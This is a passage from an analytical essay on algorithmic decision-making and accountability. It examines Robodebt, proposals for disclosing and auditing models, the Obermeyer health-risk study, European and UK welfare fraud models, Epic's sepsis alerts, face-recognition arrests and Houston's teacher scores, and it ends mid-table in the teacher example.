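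Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both concerns can be genuine, but they don't think anyone should rely on an organisation's own claims about them. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another, has its own interests and is hard to supervise. For example, a builder paid by the job may leave out insulation, knowing the homeowner can't see inside the wall. Cofone and Strandburg regard public bodies, and to some extent private companies, as agents of the public when they make decisions about people's lives. Secrecy can protect such an agent from cheats and competitors, but it can also hide carelessness, bias or a choice that benefits the agent and harms the public.

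Officials expected the package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the new income checks. A clear explanation of how the scheme averaged people's income would have helped them challenge their debts, so the government had a financial reason not to give one.

Fear of cheating could not justify that silence. Cofone and Strandburg count using information about a system as gaming only when it gets people a favourable result they don't deserve, not when it helps them avoid an unjustified decision. The wages in Robodebt were years old and employers had supplied the figures, so someone who learned the formula could have done little with it except show that a debt was wrong.

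When there is a good reason for secrecy, Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosing different things to different people. A benefits office could tell claimants which facts it uses and let a regulator see the cut-off and the weights. A company's competitors would see neither. They argue that organisations can usually reveal the main characteristics of their training data and their key design choices without helping cheats or giving away an invention. Disclosure can also help other firms improve on a product, which reduces the harm to innovation.

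### Using errors as a trigger

Cofone and Strandburg also propose a way to decide when an organisation should have to reveal more. The organisation would first publish its error rates, broken down by type of error and by group. A cheat couldn't use these figures to work out which answer to change, and a competitor couldn't use them to build the model. If one type of error was much more common than the other, or some groups fared much worse than others, the organisation would have to disclose more unless it could give a good explanation. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation, whereas Robodebt put it on the people with the debts.

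The Department for Work and Pensions' advances model would probably trigger such a presumption because of its referrals of older claimants. The department would then have to justify redacting fields in its official record, or let somebody read them.

Whether errors look skewed depends on how one counts them. The benefits office's model looks lenient because it wrongly flags 10% of correct claims and misses 30% of overpaid ones. But that amounts to 9,800 people wrongly flagged and 600 missed for overpayments, a ratio of about 16 to one. A law based on error patterns would need to specify which comparison to use, since an organisation would otherwise choose the more flattering one.

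An agency also cannot publish error rates unless it checks which of its decisions were wrong. Michigan did not have its 93% figure until it reopened old cases, more than a year after it had stopped issuing automatic findings. A disclosure rule would therefore have to require regular checks of a random sample of decisions, including cases that the system did not flag.

### Errors that no reader of the rules could find

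The strongest objection to this view is that full disclosure works much better for simple rules than for learned models. The Australian lawyers who objected to averaging in 2014 needed only a description of the method, and nobody had built the software yet. A doctor could have read every weight in the skin-lesion model without learning that it relied on surgical ink. An honest organisation that published everything could still make such a mistake, because its own engineers might not know about it.

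Cofone and Strandburg reply that organisations can disclose useful information even about a model that nobody can read, such as its error rates. Those rates could show that the skin-lesion model fails on patients whose skin has no ink on it. But if the investigators' own conclusions were biased, the published error rates would look normal, and no presumption would arise.

Better institutions would still limit the damage. If an office had to prove an overpayment before it collected any money, a wrong score would lead to an unnecessary investigation instead of a false debt. This protection is weaker when a model is used to decide who gets extra help, as some are in health care, because a patient who is not selected may never know there was a decision to challenge.

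The record of past scandals may also exaggerate the harm done by simple systems relative to learned ones. Robodebt and MiDAS are well documented partly because lawyers, journalists and tribunal members could work out what had gone wrong. A faulty weight is harder to trace than a faulty rule, so learned models may have done comparable harm that nobody has identified.

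## The view that automated decisions are easier to examine than human ones

Robodebt's averaging formula made the same mistake every time, so once the government stopped using it, it could identify the people whose debts came from averaging and refund them. Nobody can trace mistakes this way in the care hours that Arkansas nurses set by judgement before 2016, because there is no formula to rerun. A nurse could only guess how many hours a slightly different patient would have received.

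*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) builds on this difference to argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when a model is involved, provided that the law makes organisations keep the right records. The paper mainly concerns discrimination law, where a court has to decide why an employer or a college turned somebody down.

### Why human reasons are hard to check

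An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex may lie about the reason or be unaware of it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet insisted that the others had made no difference. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. A recruiter can hardly say afterwards whether one more year of experience would have changed the result.

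Statistics don't solve the problem of proving that a human decision was discriminatory. A firm may have hired only 10 people for a job in five years, while 20 qualifications could plausibly matter, so a court will rarely find two applicants who differ only in sex. A pattern across many decisions also doesn't prove discrimination in any one of them. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the US Supreme Court rejected a Black defendant's challenge to his death sentence because his evidence was statistics about other cases.

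### What an investigator can do with a model

Kleinberg and colleagues divide a learned system into two programs. The trainer learns from past cases and produces the screener, which scores new people. In the benefits office, the trainer is the procedure that set the weight of 0.8 for each house move, and the screener is the finished formula.

An investigator can rerun the screener with one fact changed. For the self-employed claimant in the earlier example, this test shows that the office reviewed the claim only because of the second house move. A program can repeat the test for every claimant on file.

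The algorithm that trains a screening model depends on three choices that people make: which outcome to predict, which features to offer, and how to train the model, including on which examples. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any discrimination in the screening model must come from these choices. Suppose a firm trains a hiring model to predict punctuality, which could count against women because they do more of the childcare. If the firm's own performance reviews never mention punctuality, a lawyer can ask why it chose that outcome. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Sunstein and colleagues attribute this advantage over human decisions to the specificity that algorithms require. A programmer has to name something measurable and cannot just look for "good workers", as a manager can.

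The investigator can also retrain the model. If the new model is much more accurate than the firm's, the firm was either careless or tampered with the result. The investigator can then run the training program on invented records in which Black applicants do better at the job than white applicants. If the resulting screener still prefers white applicants, somebody has probably hidden something in the code.

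### Invented résumés and real patients

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares two studies that Mullainathan worked on, one of biased people and one of a biased program. In the first, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with thousands of invented résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. They collected advertisements every day, faxed the résumés, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and waited months for replies. Résumés with white names got 50% more interview calls. The experiment showed bias on average, but it did not identify the firms responsible or a reliable way to change the managers' behavior.

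The program was a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) analysed the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra help if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

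Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe. To estimate how many places Black patients had lost as a result, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

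The cause was the program's label, which was the cost of a patient's care the following year. The program predicted this from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. It predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the health systems used predicted cost as a measure of need, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

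Suppose two patients have the same four conditions. One sees specialists regularly and receives $10,000 of care a year. The other can't get time off work, misses appointments and receives $8,200 of care. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first patient higher, although the second may benefit more from a nurse who arranges appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say how much of the actual gap in cost came from poverty, discrimination or mistrust of doctors, and a better label would not remove those causes.

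### The repair and what followed

The researchers trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
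| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The switch would help a health system find its sickest patients, but would make it somewhat worse at finding its most expensive ones.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The journal's summary overstates this result by saying that changing the label "eliminates" the bias. The 84% comes from a trial on the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards. That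 December, Mullainathan wrote that the team had offered health systems free help to build a less biased score and that many had accepted.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments told UnitedHealth Group to prove that the program in the study was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Their letter identified the program, which the study had not named, as Impact Pro and called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Business Insider reports that Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission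 to investigate how algorithms discriminate.

### Who holds the records

Mullainathan calls the health study "technical and rote" compared with the résumé experiment. That is true of the analysis, but the researchers first had to get the scores, claims and medical records. His 2019 talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* describes such inside access as very rare. The résumé experiment was laborious but needed no employer's permission.

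Kleinberg and colleagues accept that their argument depends on access to the models and their training data. They warn that without safeguards, models could make discrimination even harder to detect. Firms that sell models to public bodies want to keep the workings secret, and systems that retrain constantly, such as those that place online advertisements, may not save old versions. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store the training data and other components. As evidence that such a requirement is workable, they cite the American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis that required firms to record every trade in the $400 trillion swaps market. Mullainathan adds that a regulator would need money and trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked proper regulation of this kind.

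The Department for Work and Pensions can rerun its advances model on any past request, which it can't do with a caseworker's judgement. Outsiders have only a heavily redacted record and can't rerun the model, although an auditor can learn something from outputs alone.

### What changing one fact can miss

The health score did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. Checking the score against costs, the label it was trained to predict, would also have found little wrong, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the bias because they had a separate measure of illness. The benefits office has only its investigators' conclusions, so it would have to reinvestigate a random sample of claims to get a separate measure of its own.

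Some necessary facts may never have been recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by capable women and hires only women who interview badly. If interviews predict performance, the women he hires will tend to do worse than men with similar résumés, and a model trained on their records will rate women lower. An investigator with every file could still miss the reason, because nobody wrote down how the interviews went. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and say it has received little systematic study.

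### One error, many people

A mistake in a widely sold model affects everyone it scores, while a prejudiced manager harms the people who apply to one firm, and they can apply elsewhere. Changing suppliers might not have helped a hospital in 2019, because predicting cost was the normal approach across the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the 10 most widely used programs by how well they predicted cost.

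The same uniformity makes a mistake easier to fix, but only after somebody finds it. One new label could improve the scores of millions of patients, while a firm with 500 biased managers would have to change each of them.

### Complex models

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code, and reply that an investigator can run it. This works well for testing how one fact affects the decision about one claimant, but describing the model's behaviour in general is harder. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and the effect of a house move may differ in each. Many combinations are also unrealistic, since someone who moves to another district usually has a different rent and journey to work as well.

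Underspecification is a more serious difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the screener as the "mechanical result" of the trainer's three choices. But Ginjala and colleagues found that changing the random seed can change the gap between groups while hardly affecting ordinary test scores. A firm could therefore train 100 equally accurate models and keep the one that suited its prejudices. An investigator who repeated the training would not get a more accurate model, and so would find nothing wrong this way. To make the selection detectable, the firm would have to keep a record of every model it had trained, not only the one it used.

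The argument fits language models less well. An employer that asks a general-purpose language model to choose between two résumés has not picked an outcome or a set of past employees to train it on, so a lawyer has less to inspect. The model's answer may also change when the employer repeats the request or reverses the order of the résumés. An investigator can still send the model thousands of pairs and compare the averages, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers, but without waiting months for the results.

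### The standard for human judgement

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, which may be rationalisations, and nobody expects an account of what happened in the judge's brain. If such reasons are good enough from a judge, Zerilli and colleagues see no basis for rejecting a model only because nobody can follow its whole calculation.

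This argument is a good reply to anyone who would ban unreadable models and leave the same decisions to unaided officials. It is less persuasive as a reason to require little of models. A lawyer can cross-examine an official, and an official may notice something odd about a case and telephone an employer, as Australian staff did before Robodebt. If models are easier to examine, as Kleinberg and colleagues say, it is reasonable to expect more evidence about them.

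Bail decisions also show the benefit of examining a model before using it. In a simulation with New York data, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and others estimated that using a model could reduce the number of people jailed while awaiting trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. When they set the model to release as many people as the judges did, it detained slightly more people from minorities than the judges did. They then required equal release rates across races, and the model kept nearly all of its advantage. The estimates depend on statistical assumptions, because nobody knows what the people judges jailed would have done if released.

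Researchers can also apply the same test to people and programs. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding "unjustified" disparities, such as a preference for one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether intended or not. In the benefits office, an analyst could estimate each claimant's chance of being overpaid, then compare how often caseworkers and the model flagged people from different groups who had the same chance. With enough records, an office can measure bias in its staff without sending out invented claims. However, the estimates need good labels. An analyst who judged the health program by future cost would have concluded that it treated Black and white patients almost equally.

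## How much the model mattered when welfare agencies scored people for fraud

Robodebt and MiDAS followed rules that people had written, so we can't tell from them whether a learned model does extra harm. Several European agencies have used learned models to choose whose benefits to check. One way to judge how much a model mattered is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agency had chosen the same number of people by a simple written rule or at random. Harm that would have happened anyway, such as an unfair demand for repayment, did not come from the model.

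### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later. For years it treated gaps in parents' paperwork as signs of fraud. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

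The debts were so large because of a repayment rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €11,000, and the parents could prove only €800 of their €1,000 share. If the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the €11,800 of accepted costs, the parents would have owed about €183. Under the all-or-nothing rule they owed €11,000, 60 times as much.

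The harsh treatment of parents did not require a learned model. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the law left room for a proportionate one. Officials also refused a normal repayment plan to parents they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to help choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. It gave new applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data.

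O'Sullivan writes that the system penalised dual nationality, but the data protection authority found that the model distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also found that the tax authority separately kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities that it should have deleted.

Officials also discriminated without the model, by searching for organised fraud by nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a case in which a warning about some Ghanaian applicants led officials to look into every Ghanaian applicant. Other families came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose benefit the tax authority had stopped while it investigated one childminding agency. These families would have lost their money even if nobody had built a risk model.

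The model's opacity did matter inside the tax authority. According to Amnesty, an official who received a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score. With a written rule, the official would at least have known what to look for, such as an unusually high number of childcare hours. Without a reason, the official could only ask for more documents, and each request added to the risk that the parents would trigger the repayment rule.

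Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament uncovered the scandal mostly by following individual families' cases. The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law and the courts that had upheld it. The model probably made foreign parents more likely to be checked. But choosing families to check at random would have ruined a different set of families under the same repayment rule.

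### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model predicted whether an investigation would find that someone had broken the benefit rules. It was trained on records of 12,707 people the city had already investigated, and the labels did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Its 315 features included age, sex, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person.

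Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model itself. They could then run invented people through it and change one fact at a time, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. Their tests, published in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), showed that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score.

Using a model learned from data made a real difference here. No official could have written a rule telling investigators to prioritise mothers who spoke poor Dutch, because colleagues, lawyers or the city council would have objected at once. Training produced something close to that rule without anyone proposing it. The model spread the rule over hundreds of decision trees, where the same fact could raise one person's score and lower another's, so staff could not give a short explanation to people who asked why the city had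 picked them.

People still made the choices that allowed this. Somebody gave the model sex and language as features, and anyone who read the feature list could have objected without understanding the model's decision trees. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the system could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The investigations, in which officials go through people's bank statements and private lives, would have been just as unpleasant for somebody the city had picked at random.

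### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. It designed a model called Smart Check to flag new welfare applications for closer review. The model used only 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations, hired outside experts, tested it for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who opposed the whole idea.

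Smart Check was also a readable model, because anyone who had its curves could add up an applicant's score. It was an explainable boosting machine, the type of model that nearly matched the best boosted trees in the heart attack study. Rudin's proposals would have allowed its use.

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes a model Amsterdam built to flag welfare applications for investigation. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality was not a feature. The developers largely closed the gap by giving some training examples more weight than others. In a three-month trial on real applications in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often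 than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city dropped it.

The developers found these gaps by counting wrongful flags in each group. They could not have found them by reading the model, because none of its curves were for sex or nationality. The reversal may have been partly chance, since 3,400 training cases and a three-month pilot leave few cases in each group. It may also have come partly from the correction, which changed every prediction to fix the results for one group. Either way, the city could not rely on a correction that had worked on old cases to work on new ones.

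Because Amsterdam's model was readable, the city could show its critics exactly what it proposed to do, and they could argue about whether a person's past addresses should count at all. But the pilot did more to protect applicants, because it gave the city a reason to stop before using the model on everyone.

### Sweden's social insurance agency

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, began using a machine-learning model in 2013 to select claims for temporary parental benefit, which goes to parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency declined to release details of the model, saying the details could help people cheat. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet got around the refusal by using data that a government inspectorate had collected for its own review in 2018.

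The data covered claimants the model had selected and others the agency had picked at random. The random group showed how often each kind of claimant actually made mistakes, so the journalists could see whom the model selected without good reason. It was more likely to wrongly select women, people with a foreign background, people with low incomes and people without a degree. The inspectorate had questioned in 2018 whether the model treated people equally, but the agency rejected the criticism and kept using the model.

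People outside the agency could find this without seeing the model. They needed only a random sample of investigated claims, which would have worked just as well for testing a written rule or caseworkers' instincts. The journalists could show which groups the model treated unfairly, but without access to the model they could not identify the features responsible, so they could not say how to fix it.

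### Universal Credit advances

Campaigners struggled even to learn that Britain had a model for screening Universal Credit advances. The Department for Work and Pensions refused many freedom-of-information requests before confirming in its accounts in July 2022 that it was using machine learning, according to *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* by Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity later obtained an internal analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

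UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office had also mentioned some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants, which the Department for Work and Pensions was checking every week. The department's assessment, published in July 2025, found that people aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. This group accounted for only about 0.1% of the requests, because people of that age can usually claim only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit. The training data may have included too few such people for the model to judge them well, but the department withholds its description of that data, so outsiders can't check.

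The model may have wrongly flagged couples more often than single people. Couples' requests were 0.83 times as likely to be referred as those of single people, and the referrals were only 0.24 times as likely to be correct. The department called this a "good" outcome because both figures were below 1. If the model flagged 500 of every 10,000 requests from single people and was right about 200 of them, then at the department's ratios it would flag 415 of every 10,000 requests from couples and be right about only 40. That would mean 375 wrongful checks for couples and 300 for single people. Single people would face more wrongful checks if fewer than about 21% of the flags on them were right, but the department has not published that share.

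The same calculation gives a worse result for nationality. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred, and their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals. They were therefore roughly 2.3 times as likely to face a wrongful check, whatever the true share of correct flags. The IMA nevertheless closed its inquiry after the department used classified evidence to assure it that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. Amsterdam's first model had also left out nationality, and it still wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often.

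Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* quotes the head of Universal Credit saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". This is true in that any method better than a random draw must pick some people more often than others. But it doesn't justify the referrals of older people, whom the model picked more often even though it was right about them less often.

The department counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refuses the payment. Caseworkers don't know when the model has referred a request to them, so they can't simply defer to it. But they can see evidence of the claimant's circumstances, and if they were more likely to disbelieve foreign nationals, the share of "correct" referrals for that group would look normal even if the model referred too many of them.

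Because the Department for Work and Pensions does not tell caseworkers why it held up a payment, they also cannot explain the delay to a claimant who asks. According to the department's official record, claimants can appeal the payment decision in the usual way, but there is no separate process for challenging the model. Caroline Selman of Public Law Project, whom Trendall interviewed, argues that people need to know that an automated tool played a part before they can use their rights.

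The harm was small for most people, since the median delay was a day and refused claimants could apply again. The benefit was also small. Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). In 2020 the National Audit Office had put fraudulent advances at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months, and by 2024–25 the department's estimate was between nothing and £60 million a year. Schofield credited most of the improvement to the department's other controls, and in the official record the model is described only as having "contributed" to it.

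The number of people wrongly delayed is harder to estimate. The department's caseworkers refused about 2,300 flagged requests a year. If 29% of flags were right, the model would have wrongly flagged about 5,700 requests a year, and if only 6% were right, about 36,500. The department could settle the question by publishing how many requests the model flagged each year.

### The test on Universal Credit reviews

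A mistake by the model that the department is now testing for Targeted Case Review would harm claimants more. IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that researchers fear some groups would lose out. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials had earlier told a parliamentary committee that the system they were developing for these reviews had bias and was still at an early stage. The department has also piloted models aimed at particular causes of overpayment, such as undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing, UKAuthority reports. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in the department's analyses of the advances model and several pilot tools.

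MPs have had little success in getting figures. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In an answer published by UK Parliament, the minister gave none of these figures and said that models do not refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That can be true even if a model selects which claims are reviewed.

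A review can do serious harm however the department selects people for it. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes the effect of repeated reviews by a department that knew about her history of suicidal thoughts.

The model could affect how many reviews the same person goes through. It gives similar claims similar scores, so a claimant whose circumstances don't change may score high every year, even after several reviews have found nothing wrong. A written rule has the same flaw, while a random draw spreads reviews across claimants. The department could prevent this without understanding the model by barring another review for a set period after a claim passes one.

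The new model could also be an improvement, because the department's present rules find incorrect claims at about the same rate as random checks would. Even a modestly accurate model might let the department find as many errors while reviewing fewer people's claims. To know whether it does, the department would have to keep reviewing some claims at random and publish the results for each group.

### Learned, secret and open to appeal

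| Case | Learned? | Secret? | Could people appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | The selection was partly learned; a written rule set the debts | Yes | Yes, but the highest court upheld the rule until 2019 |
| Rotterdam | Yes, and unreadable | Yes, until journalists obtained the model | Against a decision on benefits, not against selection |
| Amsterdam | Yes, and readable | No | Against a decision on benefits, not against selection |
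| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Against a decision on benefits, not against selection |
| UK advances | Yes, of an undisclosed type | Largely | Against refusal of payment, not against selection |

In both the Dutch case and Robodebt, written rules led to ruinous debts, and appeals failed to stop them for years. The advances model is learned and largely secret, yet a wrongly flagged claimant is usually delayed by a day. On this evidence, the harm to each person depends far more on what an agency does after selecting them than on whether it used a learned model to select them.

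All five models selected people in ways that burdened some groups more than others, even the readable one that Amsterdam had built in the open with fairness in mind. This counts against the idea that only institutions are at fault, because Amsterdam's institutions worked about as well as anyone could ask and the model still went wrong. The results don't prove that caseworkers or written rules would have been fairer, since nobody tested them as thoroughly.

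Secrecy mainly affected how long the problem lasted. Amsterdam found the fault in its model during a three-month pilot. Rotterdam used its model for about four years, and the Swedish model had been running for five years when the inspectorate questioned it.

Appeals do little about unfair selection for investigation, even where they work well. A woman in Rotterdam who was investigated and kept her benefit had no decision to appeal, and she could not know that a man with the same record would probably not have been investigated.

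## How much the model mattered in health care, hiring, schools and policing

Welfare agencies admit that their models choose whom to check, but organisations in other fields often deny that their software decides anything. UnitedHealth says that doctors make every decision to refuse care, the software company Workday says that its tools make no hiring decisions, and police forces describe a face-recognition match as a lead for detectives. So an investigation has to ask more than whether the model was wrong, because people may have misused a correct output, or nobody may be able to work out how the decision came about.

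| Case | What is established | Could an outsider check the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alerts | The first version missed most cases; nobody measured harm to patients | Yes, a hospital with the scores and medical records could |
| Face-recognition arrests | Police arrested innocent people | Partly, if the defence learned about the search |
| Houston teacher scores | Teachers could not verify their scores; nobody showed how many were wrong | No |
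| nH Predict | Patients lost cover; the tool's part in that is in dispute | Not yet |
| Medicare's WISeR trial | Long delays; wrongful denials are alleged | No |
| Workday | Nothing yet; the discrimination is alleged | Not yet |

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, also supplied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They could test the model without seeing inside it because their hospital had its scores and the patients' outcomes.

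| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total hospital stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Doctors had also spotted most of the 843 cases the model caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics, so one in every 38 alerts was useful.

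This was a model error, probably caused by the data. One feature was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so the model could raise a patient's score because someone was already treating the infection. Another Michigan team reported in 2024 that the model did no better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors began to act. Like the skin-lesion model that relied on surgical ink, it had partly learned to detect signs that a doctor already suspected a problem.

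The 2021 study did not show that the alerts harmed anyone. Unless staff had come to rely on the model, a patient it missed was no worse off than in a hospital without it. But the false alarms took up nurses' and doctors' time.

In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more standard definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The figures above describe the version Epic replaced. Local training should reduce distribution shift, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

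### Face-recognition arrests

A face-recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and ranks the photographs in a database by how close their numbers are to the suspect's. It can do this correctly and still point to an innocent person, for example when the database has no photograph of the culprit.

Large databases make this worse. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and police use it to search 10 million licence photographs. They should expect about 10 false matches. Even if the program also finds the culprit, only about one match in 11 will be right.

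Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A search with a blurred image from the shop's camera had returned an old licence photograph of him as the ninth-best match. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not seen the theft, only the shop's video. The contractor picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The state police had warned in their report on the search that a match was a lead and did not justify an arrest.

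The line-up added much less evidence than it seemed to. The program had searched millions of faces for people who looked like the thief, so it was hardly surprising that a witness thought one of them did. An alibi, a fingerprint or a phone record would have been a separate check.

In January 2025, *The Washington Post* counted eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Reporters have documented more wrongful arrests since, including that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described and his phone records placed him miles away. Any count is a minimum, because police don't always tell defendants they used the software.

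In one of the eight cases the match was correct, so even a perfect model would not have prevented the arrest. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent cheque after the software matched him to footage from a bank. He had been there that day to pay in a genuine cheque of his own.

Model errors also contribute. The US standards agency NIST found in 2019 that many face-recognition programs produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, and most of the eight people were Black. The best programs have improved a great deal since then, but greater accuracy may not help someone who looks like the culprit. A search of millions of photographs will find closer lookalikes than a detective could find in a book of mugshots. Police have always made arrests on mistaken identifications, but without the software they would have had no reason to suspect Robert Williams.

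Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up, and they can follow both rules without a better model.

### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district used scores called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated them by comparing the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with average growth. SAS kept the method secret, so neither the district nor the teachers could recompute a score. The teachers' union sued, and its expert failed to reproduce the scores even with more access to the code than any teacher had.

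Mistakes were also hard to correct, for a reason that disclosure would not have removed. Suppose a district has three teachers, and each teacher's score is their pupils' gain minus the average gain for all three.

| Teacher | Gain on file | Score | Corrected gain | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | +2 |
| C | 12 | +2 | 6 | −2 |

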